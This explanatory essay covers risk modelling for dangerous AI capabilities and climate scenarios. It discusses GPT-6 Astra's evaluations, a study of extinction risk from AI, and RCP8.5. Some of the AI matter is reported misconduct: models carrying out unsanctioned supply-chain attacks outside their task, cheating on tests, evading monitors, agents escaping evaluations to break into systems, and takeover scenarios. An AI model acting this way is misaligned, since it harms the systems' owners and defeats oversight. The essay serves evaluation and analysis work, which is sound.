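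The required safeguard, Y, might not exist. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2024 users could still get around the refusals with the right phrasing, known as a *jailbreak*. Karnofsky called this an open problem, with no guarantee of when it would be solved. He also expected voluntary promises to fail under commercial pressure unless regulation eventually backed them. In the meantime, he thought a company might include an escape clause releasing it from its promise if a rival that ignored such rules came close to building a more capable model.

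### Whether a test can detect the capability

The commitment also assumes that someone will notice when a model gains capability X. The ideal test of the weapons tripwire would give novices the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group working without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly use easier tasks, such as exam questions in biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but passing doesn't show how close a model is, so these tests become less useful as models improve.

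GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's most capable model as of September 2026. In the safety document released with it, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI retired two older hacking tests because models had come too close to the maximum score. Astra scored 100% on a newer test, which asks models to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different published flaw and used that. Karnofsky had warned that a model might pass a test by recalling something similar from its training.

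Cheating can produce the same error. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes that a model can appear to have a capability it lacks by exploiting a loophole in a hard task. AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat. Tests can also miss a capability, since a model may fail and later succeed with better tools or instructions. Karnofsky's remedy is to leave a buffer by putting Y in place when tests suggest that X is near, before anyone is sure it has arrived. He concedes that people who think the danger is huge and imminent may never find the buffer wide enough.

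### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

When Karnofsky wrote, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed commitments, and sixteen companies had announced they would have something similar by early 2025. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause deployment and development if the required protections weren't ready.

Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This goes further than Karnofsky's escape clause, which kept the pause as the normal response and made an exception for a reckless rival. Under the new policy, any close competitor is enough. Anthropic also now has to estimate how far ahead it is, a judgement the original promise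 had avoided. Anthropic changed the promise before it fell due, which isn't the same as breaking it, but people who were counting on the pause may not care much about the difference.

The condition was met at OpenAI. "Critical" is the highest level of dangerous capability in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

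Reuters (August 2026), in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach this level. That wording is consistent with a probability of 5% or 95%. But it was enough for OpenAI to act, as Karnofsky's buffer requires, by pausing the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its tightened security controls. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards and, in the system card dated September 3, classified it as its first model at the Critical level.

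Outside evidence for the finding was strong but incomplete. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported large gains over the previous model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but Astra solved none in the top "Elite" class. OpenAI decided both whether this amounted to Critical and whether its safeguards were good enough for a release.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how good its mitigations are. Under the version of the framework that Karnofsky described, OpenAI could develop a model further only if its risk scored "high" or below *after* mitigations. Karnofsky summarised this as a pause at Critical, but the wording let work continue if the mitigations brought the score down. OpenAI encrypted its saved copies of Astra, isolated it more strictly and monitored everything it did with tools, including its written reasoning. But the company also found that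 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that in adversarial tests Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when told to. OpenAI judged Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall. Still, the test results point to a weakness in the whole scheme, because a more capable model can be better at getting around the safeguards that its capability has triggered.

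### What AISI switched off and what it measured

Testers often remove a safeguard on purpose. OpenAI's products include *classifiers*, programs that watch for dangerous activity and block it. If the classifiers were running during a test of hacking ability, the results would partly reflect how well they block the model. OpenAI explains that AISI disabled them in an earlier set of tests to measure the model's underlying capability.

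On September 28, 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack inserts harmful code into software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for the older GPT-5.5. Nobody had asked the models to carry out attacks, and the targets were outside their task.

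The 29.2% figure depends on all the conditions AISI set. The classifiers were off. According to the system card, the model faced a difficult security challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world in place of the real internet. AISI had also removed a second safeguard, a human supervisor who could refuse permission. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, but an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

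The 29.2% figure therefore measures how often this version of Astra completed a simulated attack in that situation. It doesn't measure how often Astra's sessions or security work end in an attack, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour and most users never put the model in that position. AISI ran the test without the classifiers, so the result also gives no evidence of how often they would fail on their own.

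A model's rate of completed attacks depends on both how often it tries and how skilful it is, so the more skilful of two models would have the higher rate even if both tried equally often. Skill probably doesn't fully explain Astra's higher rate, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in more unsanctioned activity generally. But OpenAI got the opposite ranking when it simulated 54,218 ordinary coding tasks from its own staff, with its monitor flagging serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Both results can be right, since a model may behave better than its predecessor at everyday work and worse in a difficult hacking test.

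The wording of the instructions affected the rate more than the choice of model did. In AISI results that OpenAI included in the system card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI ruled the internet out more explicitly. That is a 30-fold drop, whereas Astra's rate in the later test was less than five times Sol's. The 12% and the 29.2% presumably come from different versions of the test, which is another reason not to treat either as a fixed property of Astra.

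Astra also suspected that it was in a simulation, sometimes for good reasons. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. AISI couldn't determine whether this was the case, but it pointed to earlier incidents in which other companies' models had said that their surroundings were simulated and then acted against real systems. Good behaviour is equally hard to interpret. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high-effort setting, so it gave little weight to the low rates of misbehaviour it measured.

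### A condition that nobody meant to assume

A test can also include conditions its designers did not intend. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 12 out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models were given only a goal and had to find the route themselves, which is close to OpenAI's second criterion for Critical.

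However, a setup error gave the models more access to the internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started with the outer defences already breached. The test therefore measured whether a model could take over the network once it was partly inside, rather than whether it could also break in from outside, as AISI had intended. AISI disclosed the mistake and plans to test the two starting positions separately, but a reader who sees only "12 out of 12" would not know that the test had changed.

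Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the test was deliberately run with safeguards disabled and without a human security team or the cloud services that most real organisations use. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but it also thought the simulated network might be better protected than many real ones. The omissions don't all make the test too easy, so simply lowering the score would not correct for them.

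AISI also wrongly forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If the people who build the tests can't predict when models will pass them, there is a good case for commitments that don't depend on the date.

### From a test result to a risk estimate

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that a capability is a source of risk, not a risk in itself. The paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts and was inspired by the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. To estimate risk from a result like AISI's, an analyst would have to add how often the dangerous situation arises, how often an attack would get past the remaining safeguards, and how much harm it would do. The analyst would also need a baseline, because people carry out supply-chain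 attacks without AI.

Here is a rough calculation with invented inputs. Suppose a developer's agents meet a situation like the one in AISI's test 1,000 times a year, and the 29.2% attack rate carries over to the real world. That makes 292 attacks. If classifiers miss 1% of them and human-backed monitoring misses 10% of those that get past the classifiers, about 0.3 attacks a year succeed, or one every three and a half years. With the 0.4% rate from the more explicit instructions, one would succeed every 250 years. Changing the instructions would then reduce successful attacks more than adding another safeguard that stopped 90% of them.

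Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of doing this properly. In the first, *scenario-based estimation*, analysts choose representative attacks and break each one into steps. They take a baseline from past incidents, then ask experts how much a given test score should raise each step's probability, the number of attackers or the damage. The experts give ranges, and a computer draws values from these ranges many thousands of times and combines them. This gives a spread of possible yearly damage and shows which step limits the attacker most.

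The other method uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect each factor to the factors that influence it, with a table of conditional probabilities for each one. It is suited to causes that affect several safeguards at once. In the rough estimate above, multiplying 1% by 10% assumed that an attack that fools the classifiers is no more likely than any other to fool the monitors. Suppose instead that some attacks are well disguised:

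| Invented example | Share of attacks | Missed by classifiers | Missed by monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well disguised | 10% | 8% | 80% |
| Plain | 90% | 0.2% | 2% |
| All attacks | 100% | about 1% | about 10% |

The bottom row matches the earlier assumptions, but the chance that an attack gets past both safeguards is now 0.10 × 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.002 × 0.02 = 0.64%, instead of 0.1%. About 1.9 of the 292 attacks a year would succeed, more than six times the first estimate. This is another example of what reactor engineers call common-mode failure. OpenAI's findings about Astra's ability to evade monitors make it a practical concern.

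According to the paper, most current models of AI risk assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked. A Bayesian network can represent these links, but someone has to supply the probabilities, and a factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it is poorly suited to a contest in which attackers and defenders react to each other.

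Jackson and Murray don't choose between the two methods. This is perhaps unsurprising, since each helped to develop one of them, but their reasons are sound. A regulator who wants to know whether a risk has crossed a legal limit is asking a different question from a company deciding which safeguard to fund first. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but still rank the same safeguard as the most helpful, which is useful to know.

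Neither method solves the problem of checking the answer. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, which the models are meant to help prevent. Analysts can vary an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes, but this doesn't reveal scenarios they left out. Jackson and colleagues therefore warn that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk. The supply-chain estimate would be a lower bound even if every input were correct, because an agent can do harm in many other ways.

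### When the assumed failure happens

Testers had only assumed this kind of failure until it happened in July 2026. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its security evaluations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

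The July incident turned a hypothetical condition, that agents could get out of a properly isolated test, into an observed one. Before then, a sceptic could say it would never happen. Observing it also revealed something about its causes, and OpenAI tightened its controls to close the gaps that the incident had exposed.

One escape followed by one break-in is very little evidence of how likely a break-in is if agents escape. An analyst who began by treating every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely would still have a 95% range from 16% to 99% after this case. The 700 agents out of 1,200 don't help much, because they were in contact with each other and so weren't 1,200 separate trials. The case also became known because Hugging Face noticed the break-in. If other agents escaped and did no harm, nobody outside the company may have heard of it, and the known cases would make escapes look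 more dangerous than they are.

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after a configuration mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. AISI publicly reported an incident of its own, in a series of 122 runs with seven models. There the internet connection was deliberate, but the testers hadn't told the agents how they were allowed to use it. These cases make it harder to call the Hugging Face break-in a fluke. Turning them into a conditional probability would also require a count of the escapes and open connections that led to no incident, which only the developers who run the tests could provide.

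## RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction

Developers could count how many escaped AI agents do harm, but nobody can collect statistics on human extinction. People in the industry instead guess the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and call their personal estimate *p(doom)*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that no scientific method can determine this probability, and that the guesses don't all concern the same event. Some people mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

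In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, Lathrop, an engineer, and Moon, a mathematician. The team examined whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, without asking whether any AI would try or estimating the probability of extinction. In his Scientific American article about the work, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer mentions that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0 to 10%. The team doubted that such figures were much use to policymakers.

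### A hypothesis that one scenario could refute

The RAND team tried to refute its own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". The team based this hypothesis on the idea that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for any attacker to reach them all.

A single convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it, because ruling out a few scenarios reveals little about the others. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A scenario that might cause extinction could fail to meet that standard, even if any sensible government would worry about it.

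The team counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of society, so most of the argument is about the last survivors. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species.

The team considered three means of attack, all based on threats that people already regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, also lists nuclear weapons and climate change among the threats that humans have created for themselves. The RAND study treated the climate threat as malicious *geoengineering*, a deliberate attempt to heat the planet.

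### What the team granted the AI, and what it found

In the nuclear scenario, which assumes the most in the AI's favour, Vermeer supposes that an AI could somehow launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. He concludes that the explosions, the fallout and the *nuclear winter* (the cold and dark that would follow if smoke blocked the sun) would still most likely leave some people alive. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, lists three routes to such a war: a government could put AI into its nuclear decision-making, an AI could deceive the people who make the decisions, or an AI could take control of the weapons without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

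This is the study's strongest result, because the study assumes so much in the AI's favour that the AI's intelligence hardly matters. A critic would have to dispute the effects of smoke and fallout, which scientists can study without knowing anything about AI.

The team was less sure about pathogens, which it could neither rule out nor show to be a likely extinction risk. The main obstacle to extinction is that isolated communities would cut themselves off. The AI would have to find and kill these survivors after the pandemic had removed the people who kept its power stations and data centres running.

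Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer doesn't think ordinary global warming could kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The study calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but says it is unclear what AI would contribute. Dam engineers subtract the flooding that a storm would have caused anyway. Likewise, if a group of people could do as much harm without AI, the scenario is evidence of the danger of the gases rather than of AI.

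These conclusions mostly concern one means of causing extinction at a time. RAND concedes that a capable attacker might use several together, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, even a natural one. So finding that some people would survive each means alone doesn't imply that anyone would survive a combination.

Looking across the scenarios, the team concluded that an AI would need four things:

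- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer thinks an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps without meaning to. He calls each scenario "immensely challenging" to carry out, but he doesn't dismiss the possibility.

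The chance that a future AI would meet all four requirements depends on whether they are linked. If it had a 50% chance of meeting each one independently, its chance of meeting all four would be about 6%. But a system that is good enough to run factories is probably also good at persuading people. If one general ability supplied the last three requirements together, the chance of meeting all four would be 25%. Either figure would be an upper limit on the chance of success, because the team found that the four requirements were necessary but did not find that they were sufficient.

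### Sorting the premises

The table separates what the team assumed from what it worked out.

| Premise | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI aims to kill everyone | Condition | The team asked whether an attempt could succeed, not whether one would happen |
| The AI can launch every warhead | Condition | Vermeer grants it for the sake of argument |
| The AI uses nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering | Built-in mechanism | These are known threats, and an AI might have others |
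| The AI attacks while people still run the world | Built-in mechanism | It needs to hide only if people can still stop it |
| Nuclear war would leave survivors | Finding | It rests on estimates of blast, fallout and smoke |
| Pathogens might or might not suffice | Finding | The team could not settle the question |
| Potent gases could make the Earth uninhabitable | Finding | It holds whoever releases them |
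| The AI needs all four capabilities | Finding, within limits | The team derived it from these three means |
| Extinction could not happen by accident | Finding, within limits | It holds for these three means |

In the study, the team openly restricted itself to three means of extinction. Those means become a built-in mechanism in the summary, where Vermeer writes that it will be "very hard" for AI to get rid of us all. Without the restriction, that claim covers every possible means.

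The team stipulated an AI that wanted extinction, then reported that extinction would require such an AI. This isn't circular for the three means it examined, because hunting down survivors and concealing a huge chemical industry do require a purpose. But the study doesn't show that AI can't cause extinction by accident through other means, which the team never examined.

Other readers mistook the difficulty of causing extinction for a low probability of it. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* has a headline saying that AI "probably won't kill us all" and describes the outcome as "highly unlikely". But the likelihood of a difficult outcome depends on who attempts it and how often. Running a marathon in under two hours and ten minutes is very hard, for example, but someone does it at most big races because very good runners enter them. The RAND team did not examine who might attempt extinction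 or how often. The ConsumerAffairs summary also lists climate change among the unlikely routes. This is true of ordinary warming, but deliberately caused warming was the study's best candidate for a real extinction threat.

Vermeer also goes a little beyond his findings when he argues against halting AI development. He says people shouldn't give up its benefits to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". But an uncertain probability isn't necessarily a low one, and weighing a risk against a benefit takes at least a rough idea of the size of both. His other advice needs much less support, because fewer warheads, tighter control of the gases and better pandemic surveillance would help against any attacker, human or AI.

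### If the AI takes control first

The best-known objection came a month later from the Existential Risk Observatory. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), argues that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only three methods. To predict what something much cleverer than themselves would do, the researchers had in effect tried to work out how it would think.

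The Observatory also argues that an AI might take control before causing extinction. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. Its example is Rotterdam in 1940, where German bombs killed about 1,150 people and the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, then surrendered. That is roughly one death for every 8,000 people. An AI might likewise take control by showing its strength, manipulating what people believe or paying them. It could then cause extinction, if it wanted to, "by any means and over any timespan".

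If we grant the Observatory's premise, some of RAND's obstacles shrink more than others. The AI would need to deceive people only until it had taken over. It could keep human maintainers alive until it had machines to replace them, and it could take centuries to reach the last isolated people. It would still need control of physical systems, though people under its command might operate them. It would also still need the objective of causing extinction, as the Observatory acknowledges with the words "if desired". Much of the difficulty RAND found in the pathogen scenario therefore came from the pace of the attack and the assumption that humans were still in charge when it began.

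The nuclear result is more convincing. One reader objects under the post that taking control wouldn't make it easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, and that the Observatory had moved the goalposts. A commenter also asks for a concrete example of a different method, which the post doesn't give.

The word "control" builds a mechanism into the reply too. A comment defending the post argues that whoever has control over a population can "by definition" do whatever they want, and that an AI would have billions of years to do it. If that follows from the definition, it isn't evidence about the world, and the question becomes how an AI would get control so complete that nobody could ever take it back. The Dutch example doesn't help much with this. The Germans had an army in the country when they bombed Rotterdam, so taking over required more than the bombing, and the occupation ended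 after five years.

Other writers use "loss of control" for something much smaller. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also a RAND publication, applies the term to cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. The break-in at Hugging Face arguably fits that description, although humanity didn't lose its sovereignty. The definition also requires the failure to lead to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences", which puts part of the "then" into the "if". Anyone who used it to study how often a loss of control turns dangerous would therefore leave the harmless cases out of the count.

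RAND has also run an exercise that assumes the attack and studies only the response. In its *Infinite Potential* scenario on a "robot insurgency", participants played senior US security officials after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible, because the international response depended on it. Readers of a scenario that begins with "rogue AI agents attack" already know who was responsible, but a president facing a real attack would have to find out.

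### A test for built-in mechanisms

The dispute suggests a general test. An analyst can identify any cause, ability or limit (M) built into the condition, then reword the condition to leave M open. If the conclusion still follows, it doesn't depend on M. Otherwise, the analyst should either state M as a further condition or estimate how likely M is.

Take the sentence "if an AI escapes and spreads across the internet, there is an 80% chance of serious damage". People will tend to repeat it as "if an AI escapes, there is an 80% chance of serious damage". But escaping and spreading are different things, and an AI might manage one without the other. A neutral wording of the condition, A, is "an AI is running outside its developer's control". M is the ability to spread and C is the serious damage. The law of total probability then applies within the cases where A holds:

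P(C|A) = P(M|A) × P(C|A and M) + P(not M|A) × P(C|A and not M)

Suppose that 20% of the AIs that get out can spread, that 80% of those do serious damage, and that 10% of the others do. Then P(C|A) = 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. The probability is 24% rather than the apparent 80%, and a third of it comes from AIs that cannot spread, which the original sentence ignored. If nobody can estimate how many can spread, P(C|A) lies between 10% and 80%.

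As with the failed brakes, the 20% also depends on how the AI got out. An AI that broke out by itself is more likely to have the skills to spread than one that a tester released.

Even the word "escapes" implies abilities. It suggests a system that wanted to leave, found a way through a barrier and had somewhere to go. The models in Anthropic's misconfigured test environment didn't need to defeat any barrier, because the environment was connected to the internet. The phrase "running outside its developer's control" covers both cases.

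Assuming a mechanism in a scenario can also make a danger look too small. The RAND scenarios are limited to quick attacks by three particular means. The table compares these with the escape example, using invented figures for both (RAND gave none).

| | An AI gets out | An AI tries to cause extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in mechanism, M | It can spread | It attacks quickly, using only the three means |
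| Chance that M holds | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of the consequence with M | 80% | 5% |
| Chance of the consequence without M | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of the consequence with M left open | 24% | 20% |

In the right-hand column, an apparent 5% becomes 20%. The increase comes from the 30% figure, which the Observatory would have to defend, because showing that an analysis assumed a limit doesn't show that the limit affected the result. If unknown or slower methods worked no better than the three RAND examined, the answer would stay at 5% however freely the AI could choose among methods.

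RAND's condition could be reworded as "an AI tries to cause human extinction, by any means and at any pace". Under that condition, a nuclear war by itself would still probably leave survivors, and any fast attack would still have to deal with people who are scattered and forewarned. But the AI would not necessarily have to hide its actions throughout, or manage without human maintainers once the killing starts. The study therefore gives good reason to think that a sudden attack with familiar weapons would be very hard, but little reason for confidence about an AI that first gained power and then took its time. The Observatory hasn't shown how likely that is either.

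### A separate argument for every step

An analyst can also try to avoid choosing a mechanism. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) attempt this in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint of about 80 pages dated October 8, 2026, and released before peer review. They break the route to disaster into transitions. Something harmful begins, has large effects in the world and spreads. Attempts to stop it fail, the result is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and recovery fails. Each transition needs its own evidence. For example, models of linked power and communication networks show how a failure can cascade, but not that survivors could never rebuild.

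The study also lists barriers in sequence. For an AI that pursues the wrong objective, they run from technical alignment (getting the system to respect its designers' intentions) through evaluation, containment, governance and intervention to preservation and recovery. RAND's researchers stress that this is one illustrative sequence. A terrorist may get help from an AI that does exactly what its user asks, in which case alignment in the study's sense wouldn't have failed. The researchers give no probability for any step, unlike the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who assigned a probability to each premise of a similar chain.

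They also define the outcomes more carefully than most p(doom) estimates do. *Extinction* means that no living humans remain. *Irreversible civilisational collapse* means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. *Permanent disempowerment* means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way to regain it, even if people are numerous and prosperous. An existential outcome, E, is any of the three. If K is a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI played a part, then:

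P(E) = P(K) × P(E|K) + P(E and not K)

The last term covers the case where people hand over one decision after another, without any disaster, until they can't take them back. Suppose K has a 2% chance and leads to E in 5% of cases, and the gradual route has a 0.5% chance. The catastrophe contributes 0.1% and the gradual route 0.5%, so a study of catastrophes would miss five-sixths of the risk. RAND's team was interested only in extinction, so it had no reason to study the gradual route.

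P(E|K) can rise while the total risk falls, as with the target for reactor containments, so Sienicki and Sienicki advise against judging a policy by P(E|K) alone.

Their most precise result concerns a common premise in AI risk stories, that a slightly wrong objective leads to disaster. Suppose an AI picks the plan with the highest score, and every available plan's score is within 1 point of what people would really think it worth. If the best plan is worth 80 points, it scores at least 79. The plan the AI picks must also score at least 79, so it is worth at least 78. The loss is at most 2 points, or twice the error. The disaster story therefore needs a further assumption, that the error looked small on the plans the designers checked but is large on some plan they didn't. This could easily happen, because a system searching hard for high scores will tend to find such plans. The guarantee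 also protects no one if the points don't properly reflect severe harm.

The authors find similar gaps in reassuring stories. The claim that operators will switch off a misbehaving AI assumes that they will notice in time, know which machines to stop and be able to do without whatever the AI was running. These assumptions may hold for a single model in a laboratory, but that is less obvious for a system that spans several companies and keeps hospitals supplied.

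Most of the preprint's premises pass the test. The authors don't assume that advanced AI will arrive or that a capable system would seek power, and they say openly that counting extinction as existential assumes no successor species would carry on humanity's prospects. The title does worse, because most readers will take "eliminate humanity" to mean that everybody dies, yet the paper's definitions also include a future with billions of healthy people. The definition of catastrophe K also leaves open whether the AI is still active afterwards. RAND's work on isolated survivors suggests that this could matter a great deal, since survivors could recover more easily if the AI weren't trying to stop them.

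This caution limits the preprint's usefulness. Its formulas for the different pathways include factors that might matter, such as capability, autonomy and access, but no weights or scales, so readers can't use them to tell which pathway is the most dangerous or which barrier to strengthen first. Vermeer's team made a narrower claim about nuclear war, which is more useful because someone could prove it wrong.

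Permanence is the hardest premise to test. People living under a collapsed or disempowered civilisation could observe only that it hadn't recovered yet. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this, and recommend that anyone who measures a failure to recover by a certain date report exactly that.

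## The high-emissions climate scenario read as a forecast

Governments build climate scenarios into policy and regulation, so misreading one can do more practical damage than misreading a study of human extinction. The best-known case is a scenario called RCP8.5. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long criticised it, says that tens of thousands of research papers have used it or its close relatives (Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*). RCP8.5 describes what would follow from a set of assumptions, but many readers took it as a forecast of where the world was heading.

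### What RCP8.5 assumes

Greenhouse gases trap heat. Climate scientists measure the effect as *radiative forcing*, the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the planet takes in compared with pre-industrial times. RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", a year-by-year path for the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. In RCP8.5 the forcing reaches 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. The three other pathways in the set end at 2.6, 4.5 and 6.0.

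RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a post on a blog by climate scientists, explains that in 2007 the IPCC wanted pathways that spanned the published literature. The modellers had no time to write new economic scenarios, so they chose a spread of pathways that covered 99% of published ones. Climate modelling could then start with those pathways, while the matching accounts of society were left for later.

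*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes the scenario behind the highest pathway. In it, the population grows a lot, incomes grow slowly, technology and energy efficiency improve only modestly, and no government adopts a climate policy. People therefore need a great deal of energy, much of it from coal.

RCP8.5 is therefore a chain of conditions in which society determines emissions, emissions determine concentrations, and concentrations determine warming. An economist estimating the value of climate policy has to consider how much coal society burns, but a scientist studying how ice sheets melt can start from the concentrations, because the ice responds in the same way whatever the source of the gas.

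### How it became "business as usual"

The designers attached no likelihood to any of the pathways. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, notes that RCP8.5 had higher emissions than about 90% of published scenarios without climate policy. That ranking isn't a probability, because published scenarios aren't a random sample of possible futures.

RCP8.5 was the only one of the four RCP scenarios without climate policy. Researchers who wanted to compare futures with and without climate policy therefore had only one no-policy scenario to use, and "business as usual" was a convenient name for it. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre, found the label widespread in both scientific and popular writing.

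The label's meaning changed as its use spread. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a 2020 paper on coral reefs, used "business-as-usual" for a future without efforts to reduce emissions, which is close to the original condition. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a 2021 paper on South Korean policy, described RCP8.5 as what happens if current emissions continue, with 4.8 °C of warming by the end of the century. That condition is wrong, because emissions in RCP8.5 rise considerably. The paper then treated the difference in damage between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 as a guide to what policy could achieve.

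Many readers took "business as usual" to mean "what will probably happen". In 2021 Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, still defended the phrase as "100% accurate", in a passage that Pielke quotes. The phrase was defensible if it meant only a world that keeps relying on fossil fuels without climate policies, but it was a poor choice for an audience that would hear a forecast. Other authors were more careful. *Distribution of economic damages due to climate-driven sea-level rise across European regions*, a 2024 paper, for example, used the same high-emissions pathway but stated that it "does not imply a predictive claim".

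Even the defensible reading of RCP8.5, as a world without climate policy, assumes more than the absence of policy. "No climate policy" leaves open how many people there will be and how much coal they will burn, but RCP8.5 fixes both at high values. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, a 2026 Skeptical Science post, Zeke Hausfather, Glen Peters and Piers Forster compare it with the average no-policy scenario in the IPCC's latest collection, which warms the planet by about 3.5 °C by 2100. Policy and cheaper clean technology have cut expected warming by about 0.7 °C from that average but seem to have cut it by 1.7 °C when measured from RCP8.5, so a full degree of the apparent progress comes from the choice of starting point. They acknowledge that nobody knows which path the world would have taken without policy.

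### The argument of 2020

In *Emissions*, a January 2020 comment in Nature, Hausfather and Peters asked scientists to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. The Breakthrough Institute, where Hausfather then worked, gives the main figures behind the criticism in *A 3C World Is Now “Business as Usual”*. Under the policies and commitments then in place, the world was heading for about 3 °C of warming by 2100, while many "business as usual" scenarios assumed 4 °C to 5 °C. The estimate drew on 2019 reports by the International Energy Agency and the UN Environment Programme, which suggested that emissions would stay fairly flat for a few decades.

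The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt said in *BAU wow wow* (2020) that dropping the label was "fine with me, but just not very substantive". Others thought the scenario itself needed defending.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, compared the pathways with historical emissions since 2005. Total emissions under RCP8.5 were within 1% of the historical total. Schwalm and colleagues also found that RCP8.5 best matched the emissions expected up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and they considered its emissions in 2100 still "highly plausible". The pandemic didn't change their view, because they expected it to cut 2020 emissions by 4.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than 1% of the total since 2005.

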